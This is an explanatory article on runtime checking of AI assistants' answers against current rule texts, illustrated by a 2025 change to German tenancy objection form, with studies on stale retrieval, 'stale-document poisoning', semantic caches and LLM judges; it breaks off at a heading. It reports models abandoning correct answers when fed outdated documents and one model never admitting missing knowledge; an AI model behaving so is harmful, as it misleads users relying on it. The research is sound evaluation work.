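# Runtime detection of divergence between deployed AI answers and authoritative rule sources

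## What a runtime check compares

Runtime detection of divergence means comparing an AI assistant's answers about rules with the text of those rules while people are using the assistant. The rules may be statutes, benefit regulations, refund terms or a company's internal policies. All of them can change from one day to the next, often after the developer has finished training and testing the model. A person who then acts on the old wording can lose money or a home.

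A tenancy case from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models handle questions about amended German law, illustrates the problem. On 10 February 2025 a tenant receives an ordinary notice of termination from the landlord. The tenant cannot find another flat, and on 20 February emails the landlord an objection setting out the hardship the termination would cause. The landlord rejects the objection because it did not arrive as a letter signed by hand. The question is whether the tenant objected in a valid form.

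Until the end of 2024, the landlord would have been right. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection, which in German law means a document with a handwritten signature. A deregulation act, the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), then replaced *schriftlich* ("in writing") in that section with *in Textform* ("in text form"). Text form requires only a legible declaration, on a durable medium, that names the person making it. An email meets these requirements, so the tenant's objection is valid. An assistant that says in February 2025 that a signed letter is required gives a stale answer, one that was right under an earlier version of the rule but is wrong under the current one.

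The stale answer does more harm to a tenant who has already objected by email and asks whether the email counted, because a wrong "no" may lead them to give up the flat. A tenant who has not yet objected can still send a signed letter, which is valid because paper is also a durable medium, and loses little more than the postage.

### Source, version and claim

The authoritative source is the text whose wording settles the question. For the tenant, that is section 574b itself, not the landlord's letter or an advice website. The version in force is the wording that applies to the case on the relevant date, here the date of the objection.

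Finding that version takes more than opening the Code. The amending act gives no calendar date for the change to section 574b. Apart from a list of exceptions, its articles take effect on the first day of the quarter after promulgation. The Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette, published the act on 29 October 2024, so the change took effect on 1 January 2025. A transitional rule in the act keeps the old form requirements in force for leases from before 2025, but only for business premises (until 1 January 2026) and farm leases (until 1 July 2026). A residential tenant who moved in twenty years ago can therefore object by email. A system that applied the transitional rule without checking its scope would get this wrong even though it cited current text.

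An answer diverges when what it states or implies conflicts with the version of the rule in force. Implied content matters because assistants often give instructions without stating the rule. For example, "Your email has no effect, so print it, sign it and post it" doesn't mention section 574b, but it makes sense only under the old wording.

Many checks work on claims because most answers are partly right. A claim is a single statement from an answer that can be judged true or false by itself. Suppose the assistant replies, "Your email does not count. You need a signed letter, and it must reach the landlord two months before the lease ends." The version in force contradicts the first two of these three claims and supports the third, at least as a general rule. A source text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. A source may also leave a claim undecided because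 it does not address the point.

### Four errors that look alike

Wrong answers all look the same to the tenant because each is a fluent paragraph, perhaps with a section number in it. But the errors behind them differ, and detecting them takes different comparisons.

The stale answer matches a rule that used to be in force. An assistant that demands the signed letter is stating the law as it stood in December 2024. To recognise the error as staleness, a check needs the old version of the rule as well as the new one. If the answer matches the old version, the operator also knows to update the material behind it.

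An invented rule matches no version of the source. For example, the assistant might tell the tenant that a notary must certify the objection, which neither the old section 574b nor the new one requires. The rule's absence from one section proves little, because the requirement might appear elsewhere in the Code. A check therefore often labels an invented rule "undecided" when a reader would expect "contradicted".

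A misapplied rule is harder to catch, because the answer cites the right text in the right version and then draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, an answer might correctly cite the rule that text form now suffices but wrongly conclude that the tenant can send a voice message. Weidt (2025), a German lawyer, explains in *Das Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz IV in der Wohn- und Gewerberaummiete* that emails and messenger texts satisfy text form, whereas a voice message fails because it is not legible, even if the recipient's phone transcribes it automatically. An answer can also wrongly apply the text form rule to a neighbouring section. A tenant who wants to end the lease, rather than resist its end, falls under section 568, which the 2024 act did not change and which requires written form. *Basics of German Residential Tenancy Law*, an article on a lawyers' portal, notes that this requirement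 excludes email.

An answer can also state a correct rule but leave out a condition. "You can object by email" is true, but a tenant who relies on that alone can still lose, because the landlord may refuse to continue the lease if the objection arrives later than two months before the lease ends. A notice that arrives on 10 February misses the February cut-off, so under the statutory periods the lease ends on 31 May at the earliest, and the objection must arrive by 31 March. According to Weidt, an email sent at 22:35 on the last day normally counts as received on the next working day, which is too late.

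The two-month deadline has an exception. If the landlord failed to tell the tenant in good time that they may object, and in what form and by when, the tenant can still object at the first hearing of the eviction case. Weidt concludes that a termination letter that still tells the tenant to object *schriftlich* gives defective information, so the deadline falls away. An assistant that tells such a tenant "you have missed the deadline" states the main rule correctly but gives the wrong answer for this tenant. A check that only tests whether the source supports each claim will approve that answer, unless it also looks for what the answer should have included.

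An answer can also reach the right outcome by applying outdated law. If the tenant had sent a signed letter, an assistant working from the old law would have correctly called the objection valid, but for a reason that no longer holds. Prior and colleagues therefore score the conclusion and the version of the law applied separately.

### Where answers come from

A language model can answer from what it learned in training or, with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), from documents that the system fetches for the question. A model whose training data ends before January 2025 has seen only the old wording of section 574b and, at best, reports of a coming change. With RAG, the operator can update the documents without retraining the model.

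*Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) studies the customer support chatbot at AFAS, a Dutch maker of business software. The chatbot's design is typical. The system indexes the company's help documents in advance. For each question, it searches the index by similarity of meaning and by keyword, then combines the question, the documents it found and some standing instructions into one prompt, from which the model writes its answer. The model can also draw on its training, so an answer can mix information from a current document with older information from training.

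An easy way to check a RAG system's answer is to compare it with the documents the system has just retrieved. This detects answers that depart from those documents, but it misses cases where the system retrieved the wrong version of a rule, because the answer and the documents then share the same error. To detect outdated rules, the check must determine which version is in force without relying on the retrieval step.

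### When the authority is in doubt

A runtime check assumes that someone can identify the authoritative source. This is easy for section 574b but harder for some other questions.

When an agency's web page contradicts a statute, a runtime check should compare the answer with the statute, which outranks the page. For example, a city housing office might still ask for a signed letter on its page when the statute allows email. The clerk at the counter may follow the page, which is a reason for the answer to mention the discrepancy and for someone to tell the office. But agencies also settle matters that statutes leave open, such as which form to fill in or which papers to attach, and on those the agency's page may itself be the authoritative source. Which source is authoritative depends on the question, so a check that ranks whole websites in a fixed order will sometimes rank them wrongly.

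Conflicts between company pages are harder to resolve than conflicts between laws, because companies have no hierarchy of norms. Suppose the help centre promises refunds within 30 days and the terms of sale allow 14. The terms the customer accepted at purchase are the natural choice, but a customer who relied on the help page may also have an argument, depending on the country's consumer law. Software cannot decide this. The company has to name the governing page and the dates it applies, because a customer who bought in March may be covered by the March terms. Until it does, the check should report a source conflict for any answer about refunds rather than pick a page itself.

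The third difficulty is a rule that needs judgement, such as a contract term requiring "reasonable notice", where no text fixes the number of days. In the tenant's case, objecting in the correct form is not enough to stay in the flat. The tenant also needs a hardship that the landlord's legitimate interests do not justify. The Code counts it as hardship if the tenant cannot find suitable replacement housing on reasonable terms. Haufe, a German legal publisher, adds that pointing to a tight housing market is not enough, that courts expect a concrete account of the search, and that the court then weighs both sides' interests. A check can confirm that the answer states the test correctly, and it can flag an answer that turns the test into a certainty ("you will be allowed to stay") or makes up a number ("reasonable notice means 14 days"). It should return "undecided" on whether this tenant's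 hardship is sufficient, because a system that forces every verdict into yes or no will be guessing.

In all these cases the check measures whether an answer agrees with a source, not whether it is true. An English version of the Code's tenancy sections, *Leases for residential space*, still has the objection "must be declared in writing". A check that compared answers with this page would consistently approve the stale answer and flag the correct one, which would make the fault hard to notice from the check's own records. Lassche and colleagues point out that an answer with no support in the retrieved documents can be correct, and that an answer that sticks to the documents can be wrong because something important is missing. Source texts also do not contain the user's own facts. If the tenant misremembers the date of the notice, the check will approve an answer that applies the right law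 correctly but gives the wrong deadline for the actual lease.

### Where a check sits and what it can do

Checking an answer before the system sends it can prevent harm, but it delays every user, including the great majority whose answers were fine. At the time of the study, support employees at AFAS did this check themselves. They put the customer's question to the chatbot, read the reply and forwarded it only if it was correct. The company had almost 112,000 support inquiries in 2023 and a team of 70, so it wanted software to take over much of the reading. Answers rated fully true could then go out without human review, and answers rated fully untrue would never reach a customer.

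A check can also run minutes or days after the answer has gone out. It can then use slower methods and go back over old answers when a rule changes. On 1 January 2025 an operator could have searched the previous months' conversations for advice about section 574b and written to tenants whose deadlines were still open. This works only if the operator keeps the answers and can reach the users, and it comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the answer.

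Checking a random sample of answers directly protects very few people, but it does estimate how often answers diverge from the rules. If reviewers find 10 divergent answers among 500, the rate is around 2%, give or take a little over one percentage point, which is precise enough to tell whether the rate rose after a change in the law. The sample will usually miss an error confined to one rule that people rarely ask about.

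When a check flags an answer as doubtful, the system can block it, rewrite it, warn the user or escalate to a person. Blocking is safe only where silence is harmless, and a tenant with a deadline on 31 March could be harmed by getting no answer on 30 March. Rewriting means giving the model the governing text and asking again. This suits the signed-letter error because only one phrase needs correcting, but the new answer also needs checking because the model may fix one claim and get another wrong. A warning leaves the decision with the user, who asked because they did not know the rule, so it has to name the doubtful point ("check whether an email is enough") to be useful. Escalation brings in the judgement that the hardship question needs, but it takes up the time of the people the assistant was supposed to relieve, so the operator has to limit its use.

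### Two ways for a check to fail

A check raises a false alarm when it flags or refuses to approve a correct answer, and it misses a divergence when it lets a wrong answer through. In the tenant example, blocking the correct answer that the email counted would be a false alarm, and passing the demand for a signed letter would be a missed divergence. An "undecided" verdict on a correct answer is also a false alarm if the system then withholds the answer.

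Many papers use the term "false positive", which has two opposite meanings. If the checker's job is to detect errors, a false positive is a correct answer that the checker flagged, or a false alarm. If its job is to certify answers as valid, a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker approved, or a missed divergence.

A checker's "false positive rate" may mean either the share of correct answers it flags or the share of wrong answers it approves, and the two can differ widely. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a checker flags 8 of the wrong answers and 4 of the correct ones, it has flagged 4 of the 90 correct answers, a rate of 4.4%, and approved 2 of the 10 wrong answers, a rate of 20%. A buyer who compares one vendor's 4% with another's 20% may therefore be looking at two equally good products.

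## How answers go out of date when rules change

Section 574b of the German Civil Code changed on a single day, but an assistant that advises tenants has several copies of the rule, which are updated at different times. The model learned one in training. Others are in the document index, stored answers, the operator's standing instructions and the text a checker compares answers with. Any of these copies can cause an outdated answer, and correcting one does not correct the rest.

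### The model's training

A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, and the model lacks any rule change made after that date for as long as the operator keeps using it. Prior and colleagues tested two models on 115 questions about amendments to German law that came after the models' cutoffs. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so these scores overstate what the models knew. They applied the right version of the law on only 14% and 5% of the questions, respectively, and neither gave fully correct reasoning on any question. The prompt told the models to say when they lacked the information, which Claude did 22 times and ChatGPT never did. Web search raised the share of answers that applied the right version to 17% for ChatGPT and 56% for Claude, so an assistant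 that can browse may still answer from the old law.

The lag can last for years. Claude Sonnet 3.7's training data ended before the new section 574b took effect, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as 19 February 2026. A tenancy assistant built on it could therefore have given the old rule more than thirteen months after the change. Claude Opus 3, whose training data ran to August 2023 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, stayed in service until January 2026. Newer models can also lag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists training data to January 2026, a release on 9 June 2026 and retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027, so a rule that changed in February 2026 could be missing from a supported model for sixteen months.

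An operator can end the lag by moving to a model with a later cutoff. Retirement forces the move because requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. Always choosing the newest model shortens the lag but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for its lineup. A model with a later cutoff may also still give the old rule. Shortly after an amendment, nearly everything in print about section 574b still describes the signed letter, so the model's training data contains the old rule far more often than the new one.

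### The document index

RAG should shorten the lag, because an operator can replace a document in minutes. But the index holds each text as it read on the day the system fetched it. If a program fetches the Code every night, the lag is at most about a day. If an employee uploaded a PDF of the tenancy provisions in 2023, the lag has no upper limit, because it lasts until someone replaces the file.

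The web has a standard way to ask a server whether a page has changed without downloading it again, but it often fails. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes a live test in which only 11.3% of servers returned the "not modified" reply that this method needs. In practice, the operator has to download the page again and compare the text.

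An index can also include new wording before it takes effect. An operator who loaded the new wording of section 574b when the act appeared in October 2024 would have told tenants in November that an email was enough, when they still needed a signed letter.

Deleting the old wording on 1 January also causes problems. A tenant who emailed an objection in December 2024, and whose case reaches a lawyer in March, needs the December rule. For 208 of the 209 scored questions in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark on French tax law, the current article did not contain the figure that applied on the date in question. Articles in the benchmark have about four versions on average, and the one on tax-exempt income has 94. An operator who wants to answer questions about past events therefore has to keep old and new versions together.

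### Why similarity cannot tell 30 days from 60

Most RAG systems find documents by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and places passages about similar things in similar directions. The system turns the question into a vector in the same way and retrieves the passages whose vectors point most nearly the same way. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between question q and document d:

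cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Vector search scores a text by how closely its vector's direction matches that of the question, with 1 meaning the same direction. Suppose a shop's terms said "You may return goods within 30 days" until June and "within 60 days" afterwards. If a customer asks, "How long do I have to return these shoes?", both versions score almost the same because both are about returning goods within a period. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses 30 and 60 days as an example of what a search without dates cannot tell apart.

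Embeddings represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models ranked the right answer first 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.8 and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

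Better handling of numbers would not solve the shop's problem, because the customer's question contains no number to match. Neither sentence shows which one is in force. That information is in the dates and the relation between the two documents, so a vector made from the wording alone does not contain it.

When new text arrives, its similarity to an older passage is not a reliable sign that the two conflict. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Pairs in which a value had changed had an average similarity of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for pairs that said the same thing in other words, because changing a value is a smaller edit than paraphrasing. No similarity cut-off identified restatements with more than 67% precision.

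When both versions of a rule reach the model, it may answer from the old one. Yadav gave a 7-billion-parameter model pairs of old and new facts that differed only in their value, and required an answer. The model gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. The rate was lowest for software version numbers, where the higher number is usually the newer one. When the model could decline, it gave the old value less often, but it answered only 20% to 47% of the questions correctly. Each test had only 20 to 30 templated cases, and Yadav develops a rival storage system, so the tests are better evidence that this error happens than of how often it happens. Xu found a similar rate on an invented set of versioned policies, where 35.0% of answers were stale with plain similarity search. The share fell to 13.3% when the search score also included validity dates, trust in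 the source and links between documents.

Similarity search can also miss the text that ends an old rule. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a known security flaw in a software library is still open. The original warning ranks high because it contains the engineer's words. The release note that announces the fix refers to a "release" and a version number, and it ranks 420th among 2,300 documents. The German amending act is hard to find for the same reason, since its instruction to replace *schriftlich* with *in Textform* shares almost no words with a tenant's question about an email.

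Writing "superseded" into the old passage would help, but someone has to go back and do it. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) points out that operators discover a document has been replaced only after they have indexed it. The old and new wording compete in search results until someone removes the old one or gives it an end date that the search respects, a method the next section covers.

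### What one outdated document does to a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether a model trained after an amendment would recognise an old document and ignore it. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which a dated official source once supported one answer and a later source supports another. Of these, 87 come from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. For each reversal they wrote two short documents in the same format, one with the old recommendation and one with the new.

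The poisoning rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when it is given an outdated document. The researchers ask each question with no document, keep the ones the model answers correctly, and ask those again with the outdated document added. If a model answers 60 of 87 questions correctly and then gets 20 of those wrong, its rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The rate therefore isolates the damage from retrieval. It is not the share of wrong answers that users would see, because an operator's index may rarely return an outdated document and a model may already be out of date from training.

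Twelve models first answered the medical questions unaided. They scored 88% to 100% on 33 reversals of medical advice settled years before training, and 61% to 90% on 87 recent reversals. The recent questions may also be harder, so the change in advice may not explain the whole gap.

Two smaller open models then received an outdated medical document under a neutral heading that gave only its year, with no instruction to trust it. The document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to "follow the dated documentation" if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The added instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and improved none. A heading that called the old document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% even without the instruction, but made no clear difference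 to Llama's.

Larger models were no safer. The table gives the poisoning rates for the four open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested in every field. All rates are for prompts that included the instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
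| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without documents. One outdated document led it to abandon 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. These samples are too small to rank the fields.

In the medical set, when models had answered wrongly without documents, they followed up-to-date ones in 97% to 100% of trials, and no correct answer turned wrong. So these models use what the system retrieves, whether or not it still applies.

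### Dates, stated limits and re-ranking

In those trials the old and new documents recommended different things, so some models may have rated the old recommendation as more plausible. Ahmed and colleagues ruled out this explanation by testing 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. Each model received the same old document, question and two answer options twice. Only the evaluation date in the prompt changed, from a day when the old advice still applied to a day when it did not. A model that takes the date into account should choose the old answer the first time and the new one the second.

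The score is the share of old answers for the earlier date minus the share for the later date, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the date made no difference. With dates alone, the four models scored between 0.04 and 0.14. Qwen2.5-72B made the required switch on 6 of the 50 items and Llama-3.1-70B on 7. With an added plain statement of when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B made the switch on all 50 items. Llama-3.1-70B did so on 47 when the statement was in prose and on all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved much less, reaching 0.18 to 0.42.

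A label such as "Section 574b, version of 2002" therefore gives the tenancy assistant little protection against using outdated wording, because the model must work out that a later version exists and that the objection falls after the change. The label "This wording applied until 31 December 2024" gives the end date directly, and the larger models in the test could act on it. However, the operator has to know that date to write the label, and an out-of-date index won't include it.

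Llama-3.1-8B's ability to label documents as outdated did not protect its answers. When asked in a separate prompt to classify each medical document, it labeled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When the answering prompt included the same outdated recommendations and an instruction to follow the document, the model failed on 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly unaided.

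The study also tested a re-ranker meant to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Each search could return one current and two outdated documents, and the re-ranker scored each by averaging its similarity and recency scores, then adding a small bonus for words that announce a replacement. With correct dates, this lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in four comparisons, covering law and medicine with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, and three of the four gains were statistically significant. GPT-4o's rate on legal questions fell only from 70% to 61%. Without dates the gains mostly disappeared, and with wrong dates the re-ranker never chose the current document and did worse than plain similarity. Preferring the newest text would also give the wrong answer to the tenant who objected in December 2024, because the older wording applies to that case.

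The study has limits that affect how its rates can be applied. The researchers gave the model an outdated document every time, so the results show how models react to one, not how often real systems retrieve one. Each document contained only a heading and one recommended action, while a real statute or web page includes context that might help or mislead the model. The 30% and 37% figures come from two small models on about 50 medical questions each. An automatic judge classified the free-text answers and agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of the platform policy answers. GPT-5.5's result suggests that better general knowledge does not remove the problem, at least in medicine.

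### Stored answers

Many assistants store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, because this is faster and cheaper than searching and writing again. This store, called a semantic cache, matches questions by the same kind of similarity score. A tenant who asks in January whether an email objection counts may receive the answer the system wrote for someone else in December, even though the index has been correct since midnight.

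The operator usually limits the lag by giving each stored answer a fixed lifetime. Mansoor and colleagues tested this on about 8,000 questions, re-fetching the web pages behind the answers over a week. After 24 hours, one common design with a fixed lifetime for each type of question reused an answer whose source page had changed in 14.9% of its cache hits. The authors instead estimate the chance that a page has changed since the system stored the answer. For an entry of age t and a half-life h, the time in which half of such pages change, the chance is

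P = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

One study estimated a half-life of 16 days for slowly changing facts such as company policies. It assumed that finished answers go stale 1.5 times as fast as pages and allowed a 10% risk of staleness, so its system could reuse a stored policy answer for about 39 hours. With a trained version of the estimate, the share of reused answers whose source pages had changed fell to 0.1%.

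These rates overstate the harm, since pages often change without affecting the answer. A small language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 confirmed changes affected the answer's correctness. For legal rules, the formula can also understate the risk, because it treats changes as random, while section 574b changed at a known moment. An answer stored on 31 December 2024 was wrong the next morning, even though it was only a few hours old and well within any reasonable lifetime. The operator could have prevented this by deleting, at midnight, every stored answer that relied on section 574b, which requires a record of the rules behind each answer.

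### Instructions in the prompt

Operators put standing instructions, often called the system prompt, before every conversation, and these sometimes contain rules. Suppose that in 2023 the assistant told several tenants that they could object to a termination by email, which was wrong at the time. Someone corrected this by adding a line to the prompt: "Objections to termination need a handwritten signature." That line was correct for about a year, until the rule changed, and then caused the stale answer. The line has no expiry date, and updating the model and the index doesn't remove it. It stays until someone finds and edits it, and the person who wrote it may have left the company by then.

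Many operators give the model a general instruction to rely on retrieved documents rather than its training. This is sensible when the model is older than the rule, but it can do harm when the document is older than the model. Ahmed and colleagues found that an instruction of this kind roughly doubled the poisoning rate in the small models. They measured the near-perfect use of up-to-date documents with the instruction in place, so their figures do not show what an operator would lose by removing it.

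### The checker's own copy

A checker also needs a copy of the rules, which can be out of date even when the assistant is not. Prior and colleagues found that Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so they used a private website for their test. A checker's operator must likewise choose between a third party's consolidated text and one built in-house. Official amendments arrive as instructions to change words, and someone has to apply them. Until then, the checker is no better off than one that relies on the outdated English translation of the Code. Rules that an operator has rewritten as computer code are another copy that can go out of date, and a later section covers them.

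Some operators use a language model as the checker, or judge, and give it a list of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when the list has gaps in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They took 48 cases from the official index of internet standards in which one document had replaced another, and wrote answers that cited the replaced one. Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed. With a complete list, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup in the list would also catch them.

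The researchers then deleted half the links, so that 24 replaced documents appeared in the list as still in force. This table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Both texts, no list | Both texts and the list with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the same evidence in both columns but did worse when they also had the incomplete list. They passed most of the missed answers without comment. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not restore the lost catches. A warning that the list might omit replacements restored them for three of the judges, with GPT-5.5 back at 23 and Gemini at 22, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 had flagged none of the 48 older documents that had been amended but not replaced, and now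 it wrongly flagged 8. Every amended document that the judges flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer document that amended it, which suggests that the judges, like the search systems, were relying on resemblance.

The test covers whole documents that replace one another, whereas section 574b changed by a few words inside a long code, so a judge might do better or worse there. Whatever the exact rates, if Shah and colleagues' judges are typical, a checker can perform worse with a list that nobody maintains than with no list.

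## Finding the version of the rule that applies

A check compares an answer with the wording its operator has loaded, so loading the wrong version can produce a wrong verdict. For section 574b, the operator has to choose between *schriftlich* and *in Textform*, and the right choice depends on dates that are easy to confuse.

### Four dates

The publication date is the day the official text appears, which was 29 October 2024 for the change to section 574b. The effective date is the day the new wording begins to apply, here 1 January 2025. The date of the facts is the day of the event the rule is applied to, here 20 February 2025, when the tenant emailed the objection. The date of the question is the day the tenant asks the assistant, say 3 March 2025.

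Whether the email was valid depends on the wording in force when the tenant sent it. Here, the same wording was in force on the date of the question, so a check that uses that date still gets the right result. But if the tenant had emailed on 20 December 2024 and asked on 3 March, the old wording would apply and the email would be invalid. A check that used the date of the question would approve the answer "your email counted", and the tenant might miss the deadline for a valid objection. Conversely, if a tenant asks on 20 December whether an email on 5 January will be enough, the right answer is yes, but a check that uses the wording of 20 December would flag it.

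A law can enter into force on one date and apply from another, earlier or later. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) points out that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing laws in machine-readable form, has separate fields for the two dates. A single act can also have many effective dates. According to the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the act that changed section 574b has eleven, from 1 January 2024, almost ten months before publication, to 1 January 2030. A store that gave the whole act one date would misdate many of its rules.

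### Objections sent around New Year

The act's transitional rule does not cover tenants' objections, so the ordinary effective date applies to section 574b. In the tenancy example, Prior and colleagues apply the version in effect when the tenant declared the objection. On that reading, an objection emailed on 20 December falls under the old wording and one emailed on 5 January falls under the new wording.

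An email sent at 23:00 on 31 December is a harder case because the landlord may not see it until January, when the new wording applies. The act does not specify whether the date of sending or receipt determines which version to use, so a check should return "undecided". The assistant can still safely advise sending the objection again in January if the deadline has not passed.

The date alone does not identify which version of the rule applies to a business lease. The old form requirement continued to apply to leases from before 2025, but if the parties agreed a change to the lease on or after 1 January 2025, the new wording applied from that agreement. Two identical leases signed on the same day in 2019 could therefore fall under different versions in June 2025. The same act also cuts the retention period for accounting vouchers from ten years to eight, but this change applies to old vouchers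 too, if their ten years had not run out by the end of 2024. For banks and insurers, the shorter period took effect a year later.

End dates need the same care. The act keeps the old rule for business leases up to and including 1 January 2026, so Weidt dates the new rule from 2 January. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, describes the provision as expiring "as of 1 January 2026", which a program could read as ending the old rule a day early.

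Weidt shows how much can depend on the switch. In 2018 the parties to a business lease agreed in text form on a fixed end date of 30 June 2025. Text form did not meet the old law's requirements, so the lease became one of indefinite length and the parties continued it after June. On 2 January 2026 the landlord demands that the tenant leave at once, claiming that the fixed end date has become valid after all. A date lookup returns the right wording for 2 January but does not settle how that wording affects earlier events.

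### Building a store of versions

A versioned rule store is a database that keeps every wording of a rule together with the dates and cases it covers. To update it, the operator first has to notice that a rule has changed. One way is to download the consolidated text, which is the current wording with all amendments worked in, and compare it with the previous copy. This reveals a change only after the publisher has updated the text. The gazette gives earlier notice, two months in the case of section 574b, but amending acts are harder to process because, as de Martim notes, a program must apply many of their instructions in sequence to rebuild an old version. An operator who watches both can compare the wording built from the gazette with the consolidated text when it appears. A mismatch means that one of them contains an error.

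Section numbers don't reliably identify a rule over time. The 2024 act inserted a new paragraph 4 into section 556, on the tenant's right to inspect the receipts behind a service charge bill, and renumbered the old paragraph 4 as paragraph 5. A store that tracks rules by number alone would treat the old and new paragraph 4 as versions of the same rule, although they are unrelated.

The next step is to separate substantive from editorial edits. Prior and colleagues count a change as substantive if it alters rights or obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdictions. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is substantive. In the Commercial Code, the 2024 act corrects the spelling of *Konossemente* (bills of lading) to *Konnossemente*, and in another section it replaces *schriftlich* with *in Textform*. Both edits replace a single word, but only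 the second changes a requirement.

Language models make mistakes when classifying changes as substantive or editorial. Prior and colleagues told a model to select only substantive changes, yet editorial changes were among the main reasons their reviewers rejected questions. It is therefore safer to store every version and use the classification only to decide which changes to flag for a person. A wrong label may then cause a missed or unnecessary alert, but the new wording is still stored.

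For each version, the operator records the first and last day it applies and any condition on its scope, such as "leases from before 2025 without a later amendment". The operator can load a version before it takes effect. If the operator had loaded the new section 574b on 30 October 2024 with a start date of 1 January, the November answers would still have used the old wording.

### When a rule applied and when the system learned of it

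Those dates describe the law, and a second pair records when the store contained each entry. Database researchers call the first pair valid time and the second transaction time, and a store with both is bitemporal. In de Martim's account of law, transaction time is the date the official system recorded the norm, but a checker's operator also needs the date the norm reached the checker.

Suppose the program that loads new texts failed over the holidays, and the change to section 574b reached the store only on 9 January 2025. The store would then contain these entries.

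| Form required | Applies from | Applies until | In store from | In store until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed letter | Start of archive | No end date | 1 March 2023 | 8 January 2025 |
| Signed letter | Start of archive | 31 December 2024 | 9 January 2025 | Present |
| Text form | 1 January 2025 | No end date | 9 January 2025 | Present |

A lookup takes a date of the facts, f, and a date of knowledge, k, and returns the entry for which

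applies from ≤ f ≤ applies until, and in store from ≤ k ≤ in store until.

For an email sent on 3 January, a lookup with k set to today returns text form. With k set to 3 January, it returns the signed letter, the rule the assistant had that day. An operator investigating a complaint can see that the answer matched the store, but the store had not yet been updated. If the program had overwritten the old entry, the records would wrongly suggest that the system had the right rule all along. The dates also show that the answers from 1 to 8 January need re-checking. When a law takes effect retroactively, its publication date shows that nobody could have loaded it in time.

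### Reading the date and filtering before the search

The store is useful only if the system looks up the right date. Prior and colleagues extract it with a fixed text pattern, which works because their questions contain explicit dates. A real tenant is more likely to write "I emailed him just before Christmas". Even when the dates are explicit, the system can choose the wrong one. If the notice came on 20 December 2024 and the tenant objected by email on 5 January 2025, a program that takes the first date will apply the old wording and reject a valid objection. The system has to link each date to an event and pick the event that the rule applies to.

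When the date is unclear, the system can look up the rule for every plausible date. If the wording is the same for all of them, it does not need the exact date. Otherwise, it asks the tenant when they sent the email. Most rules do not change in any given month, so users would rarely see this question.

The date filter should run before the similarity search. If the search runs first and returns the six closest passages, near-identical versions of one section can fill all six places, and the date filter may then remove them all. Filtering first removes every version that did not apply on the relevant date, so the search only has to find the right section.

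If a language model writes its own database query and omits the date condition, the query still runs and returns plausible text. To avoid this, *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) proposes that the model plan the lookup and call fixed operations. The model may use approximate search to work out which provision the user means. Fixed operations then fetch the version valid on the relevant date, the surrounding article and the act that produced the wording, and they always return the same result for the same inputs. The proposal is a specification, and de Martim does not test it on questions.

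### The German statute study

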